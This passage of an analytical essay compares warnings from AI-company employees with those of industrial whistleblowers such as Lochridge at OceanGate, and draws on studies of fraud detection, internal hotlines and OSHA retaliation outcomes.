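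Contracts have silenced employees in both groups. OceanGate relied on a confidentiality agreement when it threatened Lochridge, and OpenAI's exit agreement attached a financial penalty to criticism. AIWI, citing a post on the discussion site LessWrong, says more than 500 former OpenAI employees were bound by such agreements. It says only five have publicly confirmed their release. That is compatible with OpenAI's claim to have released most of them, since people who have been released have little reason to announce it.

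OpenAI has also searched for leakers. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and internal messages, and compared these records with news articles to work out which employees had seen the leaked information. Alyeska hired detectives for much the same purpose. A company has a legitimate interest in finding an employee who gives trade secrets to a competitor, but the same search will also find one who tells a reporter about a skipped safety test.

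### The case against

Many AI warnings are forecasts, and no inspection can show whether, for example, AI is more than 10% likely to kill everyone within a decade. By contrast, OceanGate could have checked Lochridge's concern about *Titan* by scanning the hull in January 2018.

Employees may not have much of an advantage in making such forecasts. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10% and the average was 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Only 1,489 people replied, about a tenth of those contacted, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But the median is close to the figure Hubinger gave from inside Anthropic, so outsiders learn little from his figure that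 they could not have learned from the survey.

Collections of insiders' opinions have their own biases. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former AI company employees and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania reported on the project. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her too, because a lab pays her.

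Executives often share their employees' fears. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", and Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay four days after Coxon resigned, calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. In a group chat quoted by The Irish Times, one Anthropic employee wrote about Coxon, "It's what we've all been saying". Coxon's former chief executive largely agreed with him, whereas Balwani told Shultz he was wrong and Rush told Lochridge the same.

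This difference is smaller than it looks. Campbell did not tell Pierson he was wrong either. He thanked Pierson, said safety came before the schedule, and kept the line running. If an executive accepts a warning in general terms but says circumstances make it impossible to stop, the employee has achieved little more than if the executive had denied the problem. The AI executives say competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving thinks they exaggerate this and could stop unilaterally.

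Warnings about AI also attract attention that industrial workers' warnings rarely get before a disaster. Two aircraft crashed during the 18 months Pierson waited for a public hearing, while Coxon's warning reached a worldwide audience overnight. He was also not alone, since a dozen employees told The Irish Times that staff at several AI companies were meeting to organize around the risks. Lochridge had the support of a few outside experts, but he and his wife faced OceanGate's lawyers by themselves.

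Some of this contrast comes from how the cases were selected. The industrial cases are well known because a disaster or scandal followed and investigators then found old emails that few people had noticed at the time, whereas the AI cases are well known because they attracted attention immediately. An AI employee who sent her manager a careful memo last year and got no reply may be in a position much closer to Lochridge's than Coxon's was, but she would not appear in the comparison unless something went badly wrong later.

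### Which AI warnings fit the industrial pattern?

A warning fits if it describes something that a person with access could inspect. Saunders's claim about OpenAI's weak security fits, as does the report about Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in India. The warning about the exit agreements fits best because the evidence was signed contracts.

Two of the anonymous complaints also concerned harm that was already happening or that company policy allowed, and the evidence was in documents and records. In August 2025, insiders revealed a 200-page Meta document that permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. According to AIWI, 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. The following month, more than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that its chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked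 for it. xAI had sent no reports to the US clearinghouse for such material in 2024, while other AI companies sent 67,000 AI-related reports that year.

Warnings about AI most resemble earlier industrial warnings when the AI is part of a product that already has a regulator. One example is Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, including with its driver-assistance software. AIWI says his reports to US regulators contributed to the recall of two million vehicles. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but has not found another job.

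Coxon's thread, Sharma's letter and "Pacing the Frontier" do not fit, even if they are right about the danger. Robinson and Zarkesh partly fit, since company records could test parts of what they wrote.

The dismissals at OpenAI suggest that companies also distinguish between general warnings and specific disclosures. OpenAI tolerated posts about extinction but fired three researchers over information they had allegedly mishandled. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. Even if OpenAI's account of the firings is true, its employees could reasonably conclude that they may predict extinction publicly but should be very careful about describing a particular test to outsiders.

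### Are these cases typical?

Cases chosen because a disaster followed cannot show how often employees' warnings are right. Suppose 1,000 engineers at different companies each report a deadly danger, but only 20 of the dangers are real and five of those lead to disasters. A history of the disasters would include five engineers who were right and none who were wrong, although 98% of the warnings were mistaken. BP's safety committees handled hundreds of concerns, and the few that people remember after the spill cannot show how reliable the others were.

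A warning can be worth checking even if a manager doesn't know that it is probably right. If a hull scan costs little and an implosion would kill five people, the scan is worth paying for even if most such warnings are false alarms. The argument is weaker when checking means stopping a factory for weeks.

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers and spent between 90 minutes and three hours researching each. Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone outside the organization, and at least 83% eventually did. Employers retaliated against 57% to 67% of them and unjustly fired 20% to 30%. These figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

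Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample, though random, was drawn from a list of famous cases. They also say that they included only successful warnings, but their standard for success must be loose, because the sample includes Lochridge, and OceanGate kept diving for years after he complained. The figures therefore describe well-known whistleblowers and cannot show what happens to employees whose warnings are ignored forever.

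### Who exposes corporate fraud?

The study with the best sample concerns fraud rather than safety. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales started with 2,171 securities lawsuits against US companies between 1996 and 2004. They kept only companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed cases that judges dismissed or companies settled for small sums, which left 216 alleged frauds. For each, they read about 800 news articles to identify who first brought it to light.

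Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than the media (13%), industry regulators (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). Weighting the cases by the size of fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. Journalists seem to concentrate on the biggest cases, where a story helps their careers most.

The study probably undercounts employees, because the researchers could not always detect when a reporter had a secret tip from one. They also credited only whoever started the process, so they list *The Wall Street Journal* as Enron's detector, not Sherron Watkins, the vice president whom the press called the whistleblower. Theranos falls outside the sample because it was a private company. It would probably count as an employee case under the same rules, since Carreyrou credited former employees for much of the information in his first article.

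In 45% of the employee cases, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the named employees, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These are allegations, and employees with a grievance may be more willing to give their names to a reporter. Even so, the figure is higher than in Beri and Baker's sample, so Lochridge's treatment does not look exceptional among employees who expose wrongdoing openly.

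Financial rewards made a difference. In health care, where employees who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protections against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, though their data covered only a couple of years after the law passed. These findings raise doubts about the AI bills, which offer protection but no reward. But a reward calculated as a share of recovered money would be hard to apply to a danger that has not yet caused any losses.

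### Do internal reports prevent trouble?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. The records, of a kind companies rarely share, came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of reporting hotlines. About 55% of the reports concerned matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8% concerned workplace safety, and less than 1% concerned accounting.

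Companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, compares companies by how actively staff used the reporting system. An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies vary, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years.

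Stubben and Welch conclude that internal reports let managers deal with problems early. Another explanation is that well-run companies both encourage reports and get sued less. They also found that companies that used internal reporting systems heavily were more profitable and, in a smaller sample, better governed, which fits either explanation.

Still, given this result, if OpenAI had told Senator Warren that its Integrity Line received hundreds of reports, she should not have taken the number as evidence that the company was in trouble. A very low number might have been more worrying. But hotline totals are a poor guide to rare disasters, because one unanswered report about a submersible's hull would not noticeably change a company's annual total.

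### How retaliation complaints end

OSHA publishes the outcomes of retaliation complaints under each statute. The table shows its total determinations for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, the latest on its data page in May 2026.

| Outcome | All statutes | Aviation (AIR21) | Pipelines | Seamen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA found for the worker | 203 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 4 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
| Settlement | 4,570 (24%) | 81 (17%) | 4 (10%) | 10 (16%) |
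| Dismissal | 10,808 (57%) | 330 (68%) | 25 (64%) | 37 (61%) |
| Worker withdrew | 3,097 (16%) | 60 (12%) | 5 (13%) | 5 (8%) |
| Worker took the claim to court | 325 (2%) | None | 1 (3%) | 7 (11%) |
| Total | 19,003 | 484 | 39 | 61 |

OSHA almost never finds in a worker's favor. By its own count, it did so in 23 of 3,649 determinations in fiscal 2023. Settlements are far more common, so about a quarter of workers get something, though the figures do not show how much.

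Lochridge's experience was ordinary for a complaint under the Seaman's Protection Act. His case closed in fiscal 2019, when OSHA recorded ten determinations under the law. It did not find in any worker's favor that year. Four cases settled, one worker withdrew, and OSHA dismissed the other five.

OSHA may dismiss a claim because the worker missed a deadline or the statute did not cover her, so a dismissal does not mean that the safety warning was wrong. Some claims are weak, and a worker who expects to lose her job for other reasons may file one in the hope of a settlement. But an employee deciding whether to come forward will care about the overall odds, and these figures give her little reason to expect a ruling in her favor. The federal AI bill would use the aviation procedures, which have an above-average dismissal rate.

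### What AI staff say about speaking up

Much less is known about employees inside AI companies. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which AI workers said they kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. "AI workers" can include many people outside the frontier developers, so the finding may not apply to the companies that matter most here. It does point to a harm that no whistleblower statute covers, because a law can forbid a company to fire an engineer but cannot stop her colleagues from deciding that she is difficult to work with.

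AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey for staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. It covers what prevents people from speaking up, which channels they know about and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report on the answers.

AIWI will have difficulty establishing who answers its survey. The survey records no internet addresses and does not require respondents to name their employer, so AIWI relies partly on questions that only an insider should be able to answer. People with a complaint may also be keener to take part, particularly when an organization that helps whistleblowers is asking. Boeing knew who its respondents were when it asked its own workforce about undue pressure in 2016. An AI company could ask its staff the same question and publish the answer.
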